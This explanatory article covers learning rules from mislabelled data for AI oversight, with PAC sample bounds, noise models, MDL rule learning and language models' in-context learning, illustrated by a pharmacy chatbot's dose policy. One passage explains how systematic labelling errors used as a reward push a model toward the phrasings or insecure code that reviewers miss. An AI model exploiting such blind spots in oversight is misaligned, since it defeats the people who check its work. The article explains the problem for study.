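# Learning rules from noisy or mislabelled examples for AI oversight

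## Wrong labels in AI training and the kinds of error they contain

Learning from noisy labels is the branch of machine learning that deals with training data in which some of the answers are wrong. Researchers study when a learner can still find the rule the labellers had in mind, and how many examples it needs to do so. The theory dates from the 1980s. It matters for AI safety because developers train and oversee AI systems using judgements from people and other AI systems, both of which make mistakes.

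A pharmacy chain might run a customer chatbot that company policy allows to explain what a medicine is for but forbids to tell a customer how much to take. The company wants a second model to catch replies that break this policy, so an employee reads twenty past replies and marks each one "breaks the policy" or "fine". Eight of the replies actually break the policy. The employee labels three of the twenty wrongly, and nobody knows which three.

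Each reply is a *case* and each mark is a *label*. A *rule*, which theorists also call a hypothesis, is a function that assigns a label to every possible case, including replies the chatbot has not yet written. One example is "A reply breaks the policy if it tells the customer a dose." A list of the twenty marks is not a rule because it gives no label for a twenty-first reply. *Training* is the process of choosing a rule based on the labelled cases, and *generalisation* is how well that rule does on new cases.

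Leslie Valiant made "does well on new cases" precise in 1984 with the idea of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A procedure meets this standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a rule that errs on less than a fraction ε of new cases, where ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the company would want a procedure that, for at least 99 in 100 draws of the training replies, produces a rule that is wrong on fewer than 5% of future replies. The standard says "probably" because the training replies might be unrepresentative, and "approximately" because a finite sample may contain nothing about some rare kind of reply. The guarantee assumes that future replies come from the same source as the training replies. Wrong labels make learning harder because the rule's error is measured against the correct labels, but the learner sees only the ones the employee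 wrote.

### Kinds of error

The *noise rate*, written η, is the probability that a label is wrong. Three errors in twenty labels suggest a rate of about 15%, but the company can do little with that number until it knows what caused the errors.

Suppose first that a bug in the labelling software flips each mark with probability 0.15. This is *random classification noise*, in which every label flips independently with the same probability, below one half. At one half, the labels would be no better than coin tosses. The three errors could be anywhere among the twenty, and the text of a reply doesn't help predict whether its label is wrong.

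An employee who gives the chatbot the benefit of the doubt produces *class-conditional noise*, in which positive and negative cases have different error rates. Such an employee might miss three violations in ten and wrongly flag one good reply in fifty, so that most of the wrong labels fall among the eight violations. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports a real case. An AI grader made 5,000 decisions about harm in chatbot replies, and 329 of them (under 7%) differed from the human labels. The human labels marked only 146 of the 5,000 as harmful, and the grader passed 76 of those (52%) as safe. It raised false alarms on about 5% of the rest.

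The chance of a wrong label can also depend on the individual case, which is called *instance-dependent noise*. "Take 400 mg every six hours" is hard to misjudge, but a tired employee might mislabel "Most adults find that one tablet does the job" four times in ten. When the chance of error stays below a fixed bound under one half for every case, theorists call this Massart noise, and a majority vote among enough independent raters would still label each case correctly.

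Under *malicious noise*, an adversary replaces whole examples, each with some probability. Three of the twenty replies would then be forgeries, perhaps friendly messages about opening hours that the adversary has labelled as violations. These forgeries distort the mix of cases as well as the labels.

*Systematic errors*, which occur predictably on a recognisable kind of case, cause most of the problems discussed below. Suppose the employee is short of time and only searches for doses in milligrams. Five of the eight violations give the dose that way, but the other three use phrases like "a couple of tablets before bed", so the employee marks them "fine". A rule's *disagreement rate* is the fraction of the given labels that it contradicts. The rule that the company wants, "flag any reply that tells the customer a dose", contradicts three labels in twenty, or 15%. The rule "flag any reply that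 mentions milligrams" contradicts none, provided that no reply marked "fine" mentions them. A learner that minimises disagreement with the labels will pick the second rule, and ten thousand more labels from the same employee will only add to the evidence for it.

When raters use a shortcut that fails on one kind of case, the chance of a wrong label on those cases can be close to one. This is an extreme form of instance-dependent noise, and it violates the Massart bound, which requires the chance of a wrong label to stay below a constant less than one half on every example. Adding more raters who use the same shortcut does not help.

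Trained models pick up such patterns. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into sixteen types of document. Several hundred of the pages are placeholders that read "image not available", and most are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 that were labelled as something else.

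### Where wrong labels come from

Some wrong labels look like slips by hurried people. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from BeaverTails, a large public set of conversations with safety labels, in which a reply was labelled "unsafe" even though it explained that one cannot legally hack Amazon for free books.

That may have been a lapse of attention, or the rater may have reacted to the question instead of the answer. Reacting to the question would be much worse if it were a habit. In the data behind *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of 6,000 prompts were labelled "malicious", but only 1,535 of 41,944 prompt-reply pairs (under 4%) were harmful. A rater who judged replies by their prompts would label about half of them harmful, nearly always wrongly and always for the same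 reason. *Protect* (2025) reports that the developers of a commercial safety filter audited the public datasets they had gathered and found that many labels came from keyword tagging that ignored context, like the pharmacy employee's search for milligrams.

Vague instructions produce systematic errors. The creators of the tobacco collection never published definitions of their sixteen categories. Larson and Leach wrote some, checked every page against them, and found that 31% of the "letters" had a faulty label. Of those they could move to another category, 84% were memos. Vague instructions may affect AI annotators more than people. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that human coders fill gaps in written rules with training, discussion and unwritten convention, while a language model relies much more directly on the wording of the rules.

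Answer keys also contain errors, although they look more objective. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an AI audit of 1,047 medical calculation questions flagged 279 of the official answers as probably wrong. Physicians reviewed only seven of these and agreed with the audit each time. Some of the questions had no possible answer. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced bad keys in tests for language models and AI judges to mechanical labelling rules. These rules can mark a response correct because it meets a surface constraint, even when the rejected response is better. Land and Bikel also found errors that test makers had copied from older datasets without checking. In one key, the preferred response was a guide to Japanese business etiquette that claimed women are expected to take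 the lead in meetings.

AI judges now write many of the labels. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a safety benchmark of 32,460 conversations and had models from three companies label each one. They kept the labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three models agreed on the verdict and the category of harm, and people decided the other 12,327. Requiring agreement removes most errors that the models make independently but not those that all three share, so the remaining errors are likely to be systematic.

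### Errors and disagreements

Two careful employees with all the time they need might label "Most adults find that one tablet does the job" differently. If the policy doesn't settle whether a remark about most adults counts as telling *this* customer a dose, neither label is an error, because there is no correct label until the company decides what it wants.

Discussion between annotators can partly separate labelling mistakes from differences of judgement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes two annotators who labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random subset, they disagreed about 31 posts. Discussion resolved 21 of these disagreements and led to clearer guidelines, which suggests that those 21 came from slips or vague wording. A third annotator decided the other ten. This procedure gives every post a label, but whether a post is intolerant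 or merely rude is still a matter of judgement, even after a third annotator has decided.

Low agreement between two sets of labels is therefore a poor measure of error. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new human labels for prompts from an existing safety dataset, and the new labels matched the old ones only 72% of the time. This does not mean that 28% of the dataset is wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that a classifier was uncertain about, and their own annotators agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). There is no strong reason to treat either set of labels as the correct one.

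Larson and Leach put the share of faulty labels in the tobacco collection at 10.5%. Only 3.8% of the pages had a wrong label and a single right replacement. Another 5.2% fitted none of the sixteen categories, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Most theory of noisy labels assumes that every case has one correct label, so it applies directly only to the 3.8%. Where people differ over values, such as how harsh a joke about religion may be, someone has to choose a policy before there is a rule to learn.

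### How many labels are wrong

In the best-known estimate for safety data, Zhu and colleagues reported that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong across eleven datasets built from public safety benchmarks, with a range from about 2% to 15%. Their algorithm converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the texts with the most similar numbers, and flags a label that differs from the labels of those texts. The 6.16% is the share of labels that the algorithm flagged, and people checked only a small part of the flagged labels.

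In that check, in-house raters re-examined 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged labels from one dataset of online comments. They found 415 errors among the flagged labels, so most of the flags were wrong, and 189 among the unflagged ones. The algorithm had flagged just under 5% of the dataset. Weighting the two groups accordingly suggests that the raters would have rejected about 20% of all its labels, four times the published figure. Some of those rejections surely reflect disagreement between raters, since Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic once 30% of its original raters had called it toxic.

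The dataset at the top of their range, at 15%, has a different problem. Its original labels recorded which of two conversations was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and treated the less harmful conversation as harmless, although both might have been harmful.

A more recent audit also suggests an error rate above 6%. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents argue over whether a reply breaks a written policy, and asked three people to review the replies it flagged as violations. The reviewers unanimously overturned 14.67% of the sampled labels in BeaverTails, where Zhu's algorithm had flagged 7%, and 14.44% in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. Each sample contained fewer than 300 conversations. The reviewers saw only flagged replies, so they could not find harmless replies that the system had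 passed but that were labelled unsafe in the dataset.

Wrong labels are also common in datasets selected for difficulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that human checks found wrong labels on 41% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a set that image classifiers tend to get wrong. This is partly due to the selection, because a classifier that correctly recognises what is in a mislabelled picture is scored as wrong, which makes the picture seem hard.

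Larson and Leach's 10.5% figure has nothing to do with safety, but its method was the most thorough of all, with seven volunteers looking at all 400,000 pages over about two years. Manual review was necessary because automatic error detection works poorly on systematic errors. A model trained on the faulty labels learns the faulty convention and then assigns high confidence to the labels that follow it. Zhu's comparison of neighbours has the same weakness. If every reply that gives a dose in words is labelled "fine", each one agrees with its neighbours and the algorithm flags none of them. Automatic estimates of label error are therefore probably too low, and they miss the most harmful errors.

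### When the labels steer the model

The pharmacy's second model only sorts replies, but developers also use labels to shape what a model writes. In training from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains a *reward model* to predict their judgements. The original model then produces many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the original model towards outputs that scored well. Where a task has a checkable answer, a *verifier* can replace the reward model. A verifier is an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, which run a program and compare its results with the expected ones.

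Systematic errors do more damage in a reward than in a filter. A filter that misses doses written in words lets through whichever such replies the chatbot happens to write. If the company uses the same filter as a reward, the chatbot loses marks for "400 mg" but not for "a couple of tablets before bed", so training pushes it towards the wording that the employee overlooked. Random flips create no such incentive, because no wording makes a flip more likely.

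The pharmacy employee could recognise a dose on a second reading, but a second reading may not help with tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, such as checking a very large change to a company's software. Methods for supervising AI systems on such tasks are called *scalable oversight*. A reviewer who cannot see a certain kind of security hole will approve every program that contains one, and so will colleagues with the same training. Their labels fit the rule "write what the reviewer approves" perfectly and the rule "write secure code" slightly less well. The two rules give different answers on exactly the programs that the reviewer cannot judge.

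## Choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest labels

The most direct way to learn a rule from labelled examples is to list some candidate rules and cross out every one that contradicts a label. When all the labels are correct and the true rule is on the list, this works well. Suppose the pharmacy has N candidate rules for spotting replies that tell a customer how much to take, and call a rule *bad* if it errs on a fraction ε or more of replies. A bad rule agrees with the correct label on a random reply with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives m replies with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The list contains fewer than N bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below N × e^(−εm). That chance is no more than δ once

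m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ).

With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 100 replies are enough.

A single wrong label can break this method. The true rule contradicts every wrong label, so the learner crosses it out at the first one. The list then ends up either empty or containing only rules that happen to fit the mistake. Collecting more data makes the problem worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, the true rule has a 37% chance of surviving 100 labels and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

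*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proposed keeping the rule that contradicts the fewest labels, even if it contradicts many. The paper also introduced the model of random classification noise. Its running example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by searching luggage. The official occasionally overlooks a stash, or detains an ordinary traveller because someone else hid contraband in their bag. Angluin and Laird proved that if these mistakes fit the random noise model, the official can still learn a rule of any desired accuracy.

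### Why the true rule still has the fewest disagreements

A rule's true error, d, is the fraction of cases it gets wrong. The rule can contradict the label on a new example in two ways.

The rule is wrong with probability d, and the label is right with probability 1 − η. Labels are flipped independently of the case, so both happen with probability d(1 − η).

The rule can also be right while the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. If the rule and the label are both wrong they agree, because there are only two possible labels. Adding the two probabilities gives

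disagreement rate = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d.

The true rule has d = 0, so its expected disagreement rate is η. A rule's expected disagreement rate rises with its true error d, because 1 − 2η is positive when η is below one half. If the pharmacy's labelling software flips 15% of labels, then on average the true rule contradicts 15% of them, a rule with a true error of 10% contradicts 22%, and a rule with a true error of 30% contradicts 36%.

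When labels are flipped at random, a learner with enough data can therefore rank rules by how often they contradict the noisy labels and get the same ranking as it would from correct labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, points out that this holds even when the true rule is not among the candidates, and the best candidate still has the lowest expected disagreement rate.

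Flipped labels shrink the difference between rules' disagreement rates. If two rules' true errors differ by 10 percentage points, their disagreement rates differ by only 10 × (1 − 2η) points, where η is the noise rate. That is 8 points at a noise rate of 0.1 and 2 points at 0.4. At 0.5 the difference disappears, and above 0.5 the order reverses, so the learner would pick the rule that is wrong most often.

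### How many examples are enough

The identity describes expected rates, but the learner has only a finite sample, in which a bad rule may contradict fewer labels than a good one by chance. The sample has to be large enough that probably no bad rule on the list does so.

A bad rule's expected disagreement rate is at least η + ε(1 − 2η), which exceeds the true rule's rate by at least ε(1 − 2η). If every rule's observed rate differs from its expected rate by less than half this gap, the true rule has a lower observed rate than every bad rule, so a learner that minimises disagreements can't choose a bad rule.

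Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an observed rate strays. For m independent examples, it puts the probability that a rule's observed rate misses its expected rate by ξ or more at no more than 2e^(−2mξ²). Setting ξ to half the gap, ε(1 − 2η)/2, turns this into 2e^(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). The probability that at least one of N rules strays is at most N times as large, a step known as the union bound. Requiring the result to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

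m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

This is Angluin and Laird's theorem as Diochnos states it. The table applies it to 1,000 candidate rules with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first row uses the bound for the learner that accepts only rules that match every label, because that learner is safe when there is no noise.

| Noise rate η | Expected disagreement, true rule | Expected disagreement, rule with 10% true error | Examples that suffice |
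|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | about 3,300 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 34% | about 13,200 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | about 53,000 |

The number of examples needed rises steeply as the noise rate approaches one half, from about 212,000 at a rate of 0.45 to about 5.3 million at 0.49. The number of candidate rules, N, matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand candidate rules to a million raises the requirement by about 65%. The formula doesn't cover computing time, and for some kinds of rule, finding the one with the fewest disagreements takes an impractical amount of computing.

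These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Most of the jump from 100 to 3,300 comes from the method of proof. With η = 0, the noisy formula still gives about 2,100 examples for a problem that the consistent learner solves with 100, because the formula has ε² in the denominator. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird's doctoral dissertation already contained a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

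It is fairly easy to see where the saving comes from. The proof above estimates each rule's disagreement rate separately, although the learner only needs to know which of two rules has the lower one. A bad rule and the true rule give the same answer on most cases, and on those cases a wrong label counts equally against both. Only the cases where they differ can separate them. If the sample contains k such cases, the bad rule can tie or win only if at least half of those k labels are wrong, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of that is at most e^(−k(1 − 2η)²/2). On average k is at least εm. Averaging over the possible values of k and applying the union bound gives a smaller sufficient number:

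m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − e^(−(1 − 2η)²/2))).

For the same 1,000 rules, this comes to about 360 examples at a noise rate of 0.1, 1,300 at 0.3 and 5,000 at 0.4. These are roughly a tenth of the figures in the table, and a much better guide to how many examples are needed when labels are flipped at random.

### How few examples could be enough

Even a cleverer learner can't avoid the factor (1 − 2η)². The proofs measure the variety of the candidate rules by their *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which also works for infinite lists of rules. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "flag a reply if it mentions more than t milligrams", for any t, have a VC dimension of 1, because for any single amount, one choice of t flags it and another passes it, but no choice flags the smaller of two amounts and passes the larger.

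*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends Laird's result to such classes. Up to logarithmic factors, a learner that minimises disagreements needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε(1 − 2η)². The paper also uses a lower bound by Simon to prove that no learner can succeed with significantly fewer examples. Minimising disagreements therefore makes close to the best possible use of the labels, leaving aside computing time.

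Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, proved a slightly stronger lower bound by counting information. A learner needs a certain number of bits to identify a rule to within ε, and a reliable yes-or-no label supplies at most one. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the maximum falls to about 0.53 bits, and at 40% it falls to about 0.03. For many natural classes of rule, a constant rate of noise adds a factor of log(1/ε) to the number of examples needed, so the relative increase is larger when the target accuracy is higher. This holds even if the learner knows the noise rate and the exact mix of cases in advance.

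The squared factor affects how best to spend a labelling budget. Suppose the company can hire three raters who each mislabel 30% of replies, independently of one another. A majority vote among them is wrong on 21.6% of replies, which cuts the number of replies needed from the table's 13,200 to about 6,600. But each reply now needs three labels, so the company pays for nearly 20,000 labels instead of 13,200. If fresh replies are cheap to collect, the company does better to give each reply to only one rater.

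### Estimating the noise rate from the labels

The learner can choose a rule without the noise rate η, because it only counts contradictions. Calculating how many examples are enough requires either η or an upper bound on it that is below one half. Using a larger noise rate in the formula only increases the sample size.

Angluin and Laird showed how to get such a bound without checking any labels. The true rule's expected disagreement rate is η and no other rule's is lower, so with enough data the lowest disagreement rate on the list estimates the noise rate. Deciding how much data is enough is hard because η's distance from one half is unknown in advance. If η is very close to one half, only a very precise estimate can distinguish them.

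Their procedure first guesses that η is below 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, each time halving the distance between the guess and one half. In every round it draws a new, larger sample, finds the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates, and stops if that rate is below the current guess by a safety margin, which starts at 1/8 and halves each round.

If the pharmacy's software flips 15% of labels, the best rule contradicts about 15% of the roughly 360 examples that the first round needs for the same 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05. The procedure stops only if this rate is below 12.5%, so it will probably go on to a second round with about 1,530 new examples. The guess is now 37.5% and the margin 6.25 points, so the rate must be below 31.25%. A rate of 15% is well below that, and the procedure returns 37.5% as its upper bound.

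That bound is valid but loose, and using it in Angluin and Laird's formula raises the requirement from about 4,300 examples to about 33,900. Diochnos proves that whenever the procedure succeeds, its bound is at least a quarter as far from one half as the true noise rate is, so the requirement grows at most sixteenfold. The company can get a tighter bound from the data it already has. The second sample is large enough that, with high probability, every rule's observed rate is within 6.25 percentage points of its expected rate. A lowest observed rate of 15% therefore implies a noise rate of at most about 21%, for which the formula gives about 6,400 examples.

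All of this depends on the true rule being on the list. If the best candidate has a true error of 10% and the noise rate is 15%, that candidate disagrees with 22% of the labels, and the company would overestimate the noise. The company would need some trusted labels, in addition to the disagreement rates, to tell whether it had a perfect rule with 22% of the labels wrong or a flawed rule with 15% wrong.

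### What the theorem assumes

If the true rule isn't on the list, the choice of rule suffers less than the estimate of the noise. With the sample size in the theorem, the learner still gets within ε of the best candidate, but the best candidate may not be good enough. A pharmacy whose candidate rules all search for particular words won't find one that recognises "the same again before bed" as a dose, however many labels it buys.

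Like any PAC guarantee, the theorem also stops holding if the mix of cases changes, for instance because the chatbot starts selling children's syrup by the teaspoon. For the same reason, the noise must affect only the labels. Angluin and Laird give the example of a bad transmission line that garbles the description of a case as well as its label. The learner would then fit a rule to the garbled descriptions, and a low error on those may not be what anyone wants.

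The result, though, depends mostly on the assumption that labels flip independently and at the same rate for every case. Deriving the identity involves multiplying the chance that the rule is wrong by the chance that the label is right, which is valid only if the two are unrelated. Angluin and Laird describe a small example where they are related. It has two kinds of case, both positive. The common kind makes up 90% of cases and is mislabelled 48% of the time, while the rare kind makes up 10% and is mislabelled 60% of the time. Fewer than half of all labels are wrong, yet the true rule, which calls every case positive, contradicts 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that calls the rare kind negative contradicts only 47.2%. A learner that minimises disagreements will therefore choose the worse rule, and more data makes this outcome more certain.

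*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy when labels are flipped at random, at any fixed rate below one half. Under several kinds of adversarial noise, by contrast, no learner can get its error much below the noise rate, however many examples it has.

The estimate of the noise rate fails in the same circumstances, with no sign that it has failed. The milligram rule can agree with every label from the employee who searched only for milligrams. The lowest disagreement rate would then be zero, and a company that used it to estimate the noise rate would conclude that its labels were perfect.

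## Learning a rule from a handful of examples

A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements needs hundreds or thousands of examples before its choice is reliable, and people often supply far fewer. A developer might paste ten labelled replies into a prompt and expect a language model to work out the policy. Ten labels alone can't reliably identify the right rule. A rule that answers at random matches all ten about once in 1,024 tries, so among 1,000 such rules, about one will fit perfectly by luck and about eleven will contradict at most one label. The learner also needs some idea of which rules are plausible before it sees any labels.

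### What one odd label is worth

Bayes' rule combines the two sources of information. The probability of a rule after seeing the labels is proportional to its *prior*, which is its probability beforehand, times its *likelihood*, which is the probability of getting those labels if the rule is true. When labels flip at random with probability η, every label that the rule matches contributes a factor of 1 − η to the likelihood, and every label that it contradicts contributes η. A rule that contradicts k of m labels therefore has likelihood

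η^k × (1 − η)^(m − k),

and each extra disagreement divides the likelihood by (1 − η)/η.

Suppose the pharmacy's employee labels ten replies, and nine of the labels fit the rule "flag any reply that tells the customer a dose". The tenth reply is "Your prescription label says one tablet a day", which the employee marked "fine". That could be a mistake, or it could be deliberate if the company lets the chatbot repeat what a pharmacist has already printed. A second rule, "flag any reply that tells the customer a dose, unless it repeats the prescription label", fits all ten labels.

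If 20% of labels are wrong, the simple rule has a likelihood of 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 0.027, and the rule with the exception has a likelihood of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, which is four times as high. The simple rule is still more probable overall if the company initially considered it more than four times as plausible as the rule with the exception.

A common way to set the prior is by length. A rule that takes L bits to write down gets a prior proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves it. The most probable rule is the one with the shortest total message, counting the bits for the rule and for the labels given the rule. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the exception correspond to a saving of 2 bits on the labels, so the learner should add the exception only if it takes fewer than 2 bits to write.

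If only 5% of labels are wrong, the odds for the exception rise to 19 to 1, or about 4.2 bits. An exception that takes 3 bits to describe would then be included in the rule, whereas at the first noise rate it would be ignored as a mistake, even though the ten labels are the same.

Real exceptions usually take more than 3 bits to specify. If the company can think of fifty equally plausible ones, naming one takes 5.6 bits. At a noise rate of 20%, the learner should accept an exception only after seeing three odd labels that fit it, and at 5% it needs two. One label is enough only if fewer than about 2% of labels are wrong.

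Ten labels are also too few to estimate the noise rate, and any estimate depends on the rule, since one of the ten labels is wrong under the simple rule and none is wrong under the rule with the exception. A company that knows nothing about the noise rate could treat every value below one half as equally likely and average over them. This gives odds of about 10 to 1 for the exception, or 3.3 bits.

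Cognitive scientists use the same arithmetic to model how people learn categories. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), a model draws a million logical formulas from a grammar that produces short ones more often, and uses their frequencies as the prior. The chance that an example is mislabelled is set to about 6% or 0.5%. A label that doesn't fit a rule counts as 4 bits of evidence against it at the first setting and 7.5 at the second. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) analyses how many examples it takes to learn an exception, using vervet monkeys as an illustration. A vervet's alarm call usually means that an eagle is nearby, but one monkey, Brutus, is nearly always wrong. Learning this exception takes 5 to 10 examples of Brutus's calls if the prior treats exceptions as common, and more if it penalises them as heavily as any other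 new rule.

### Occam algorithms

A guarantee that doesn't depend on believing the prior also supports preferring short rules. An *Occam algorithm* efficiently finds a fairly short rule that matches every label. The rule need not be the shortest, which is often impractical to find, but its length must grow more slowly than the number of examples. There are few short rules, so one that fits a large sample is unlikely to do so by luck.

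Sakakibara (1990), in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, extended the idea to random classification noise. The noise-tolerant version may contradict some of the labels, as long as the fraction stays below

η + ε(1 − 2η)/2.

This threshold is halfway between the expected disagreement rates of the true rule and of a rule with true error ε. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, those rates are 20% and 26%, so the algorithm accepts a short rule that contradicts up to 23% of the labels. The limit on length stops the algorithm from memorising the wrong labels, because a list of them all grows in proportion to the sample.

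The company has to estimate η to use the threshold, and an estimate that is too high lets bad rules pass. If the company assumes that 20% of the labels are wrong but only 5% are, a rule that errs on 15% of replies will contradict about 18.5% of the labels and pass. The guarantee also requires at least 4,100 examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 under Sakakibara's formula, before accounting for the rule's length. With ten examples, a preference for short rules is only as reliable as the assumption that the true rule is short.

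### Programs that learn explicit rules

*Inductive logic programming* is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for a rule built from explicit conditions, called literals. A program required to fit every label can always do so by adding a clause for each example that doesn't fit, as *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) illustrates.

*Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) introduces MaxSynth, a learner that penalises those clauses for their length. It finds the rule with the minimal description length (MDL), meaning the lowest total of literals plus training errors, so it adds an exception only if doing so removes more errors than it adds literals. The table compares MaxSynth with Popper, a similar learner that rejects any rule that covers a negative example. In Zendo, players guess a secret rule about arrangements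 of pieces. The other two tasks are to work out the rules of a game from records of play.

| Task | Learner | Accuracy, clean labels | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins game | MaxSynth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coins game | Popper | 100% | 54% | 50% |
| Zendo, second task | MaxSynth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zendo, second task | Popper | 100% | 64% | 58% |
| "md" game | MaxSynth | 75% | 65% | 58% |
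| "md" game | Popper | 100% | 76% | 68% |

MaxSynth did significantly better than Popper on 25 of 42 tasks and significantly worse on four. In the "md" game, MaxSynth lost even when every label was correct. Popper found a rule with 11 literals that fitted every example. MaxSynth chose a rule with 5 literals that got two positive examples wrong, because 5 literals plus 2 errors is less than 11 literals. It therefore treated two correct labels as noise and missed part of the real rule.

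This kind of scoring does badly with very few examples. Hocquette and Cropper (2026) tested seven scoring methods on more than 1,000 tasks in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*. Description length gave the best accuracy when there were more than 100 positive examples, but it did poorly with fewer than ten, and on one task about satellite faults it learned nothing. In the pharmacy's case, if three of the ten replies are violations, the empty rule, which flags nothing, scores 3, while a perfect rule with four literals scores 4. The lowest score wins, so the learner picks the empty rule and misses all three violations.

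Hocquette and Cropper also tested the preference for short rules separately, by using length only to break ties. The preference made a significant difference on artificial puzzles, which designers tend to build around simple rules, but not on real-world data. On the Alzheimer's drug data, it lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. A company policy shaped by past legal advice may well be closer to the real-world data than to the puzzles.

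Counting an error as equal to one literal is crude, because the penalty for an error then stays the same whatever the noise rate. In *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the length of the message in bits, with an explicit prior on how often the rule will be wrong. In their small example, a learner sees that 2 and 5 belong to a set and that 3 doesn't. The hypothesis "the number is prime" gives a message of 17.5 bits. Naming the condition takes 2 bits, and the one label the rule gets wrong takes about 3 bits. Most of the rest states how reliable the rule is and how many examples it covers.

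This method beat the cruder count at every sample size from 1 to 500. The gain was largest, at 6.8 percentage points, with a single training example, where the result depends almost entirely on the prior. On noisy data, the two methods were not significantly different. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their prior was too optimistic, and the noise levels support this. For the noisy tasks, the prior implied that a rule would be wrong on about one label in 5,000, while the experiment reassigned between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random.

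### Language models and wrong labels in the prompt

In *in-context learning*, a language model learns a rule from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Nobody writes down the model's prior or noise rate, so researchers infer both from its behaviour. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences that either a simple or a more complex process could have produced. The networks favoured the simplest process that explained the examples, much as a Bayesian calculation would, and GPT-4 did something similar on logic puzzles.

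The early experiments on wrong labels measured how far examples could override what a model had learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models such as GPT-3 and PaLM familiar classification tasks with 16 examples per class, flipped a growing share of the example labels, and scored the answers against the correct labels. On most tasks, large models became less accurate as more labels were flipped, while small models kept answering as before. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same pattern in other model families. The large models' greater ability to learn a new rule from the prompt also made them easier to mislead.

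*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that pretraining can be hard to override. It used a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but with "yes" and "no" swapped. Examples in the prompt worked very poorly, and models fine-tuned on the swapped labels did much better.

But flipping every label amounts to setting a new rule, so a test of noise needs a few wrong examples among many right ones. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples of an unknown rule and warned them that some might be wrong. The model had to write the rule as a short computer program, which counted as correct only if it gave the right output on ten new cases. Some puzzles were ciphers. The Caesar cipher shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and the Atbash cipher swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on.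 Other puzzles were operations on lists of numbers, such as sorting or filtering. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each of two models solved when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

| Puzzle | Model | No wrong examples | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | GPT-4o | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| Caesar | DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
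| Atbash | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| Atbash | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 16.7 |
| Lists | GPT-4o | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| Lists | DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |

GPT-4o mostly ignored wrong examples when the rule was the well-known Caesar cipher, but did much worse with the less familiar Atbash. DeepSeek-V3's sharp drop on Caesar came largely from having to answer immediately, since when it could reason step by step, it solved 80.5% of problems with one wrong example in ten.

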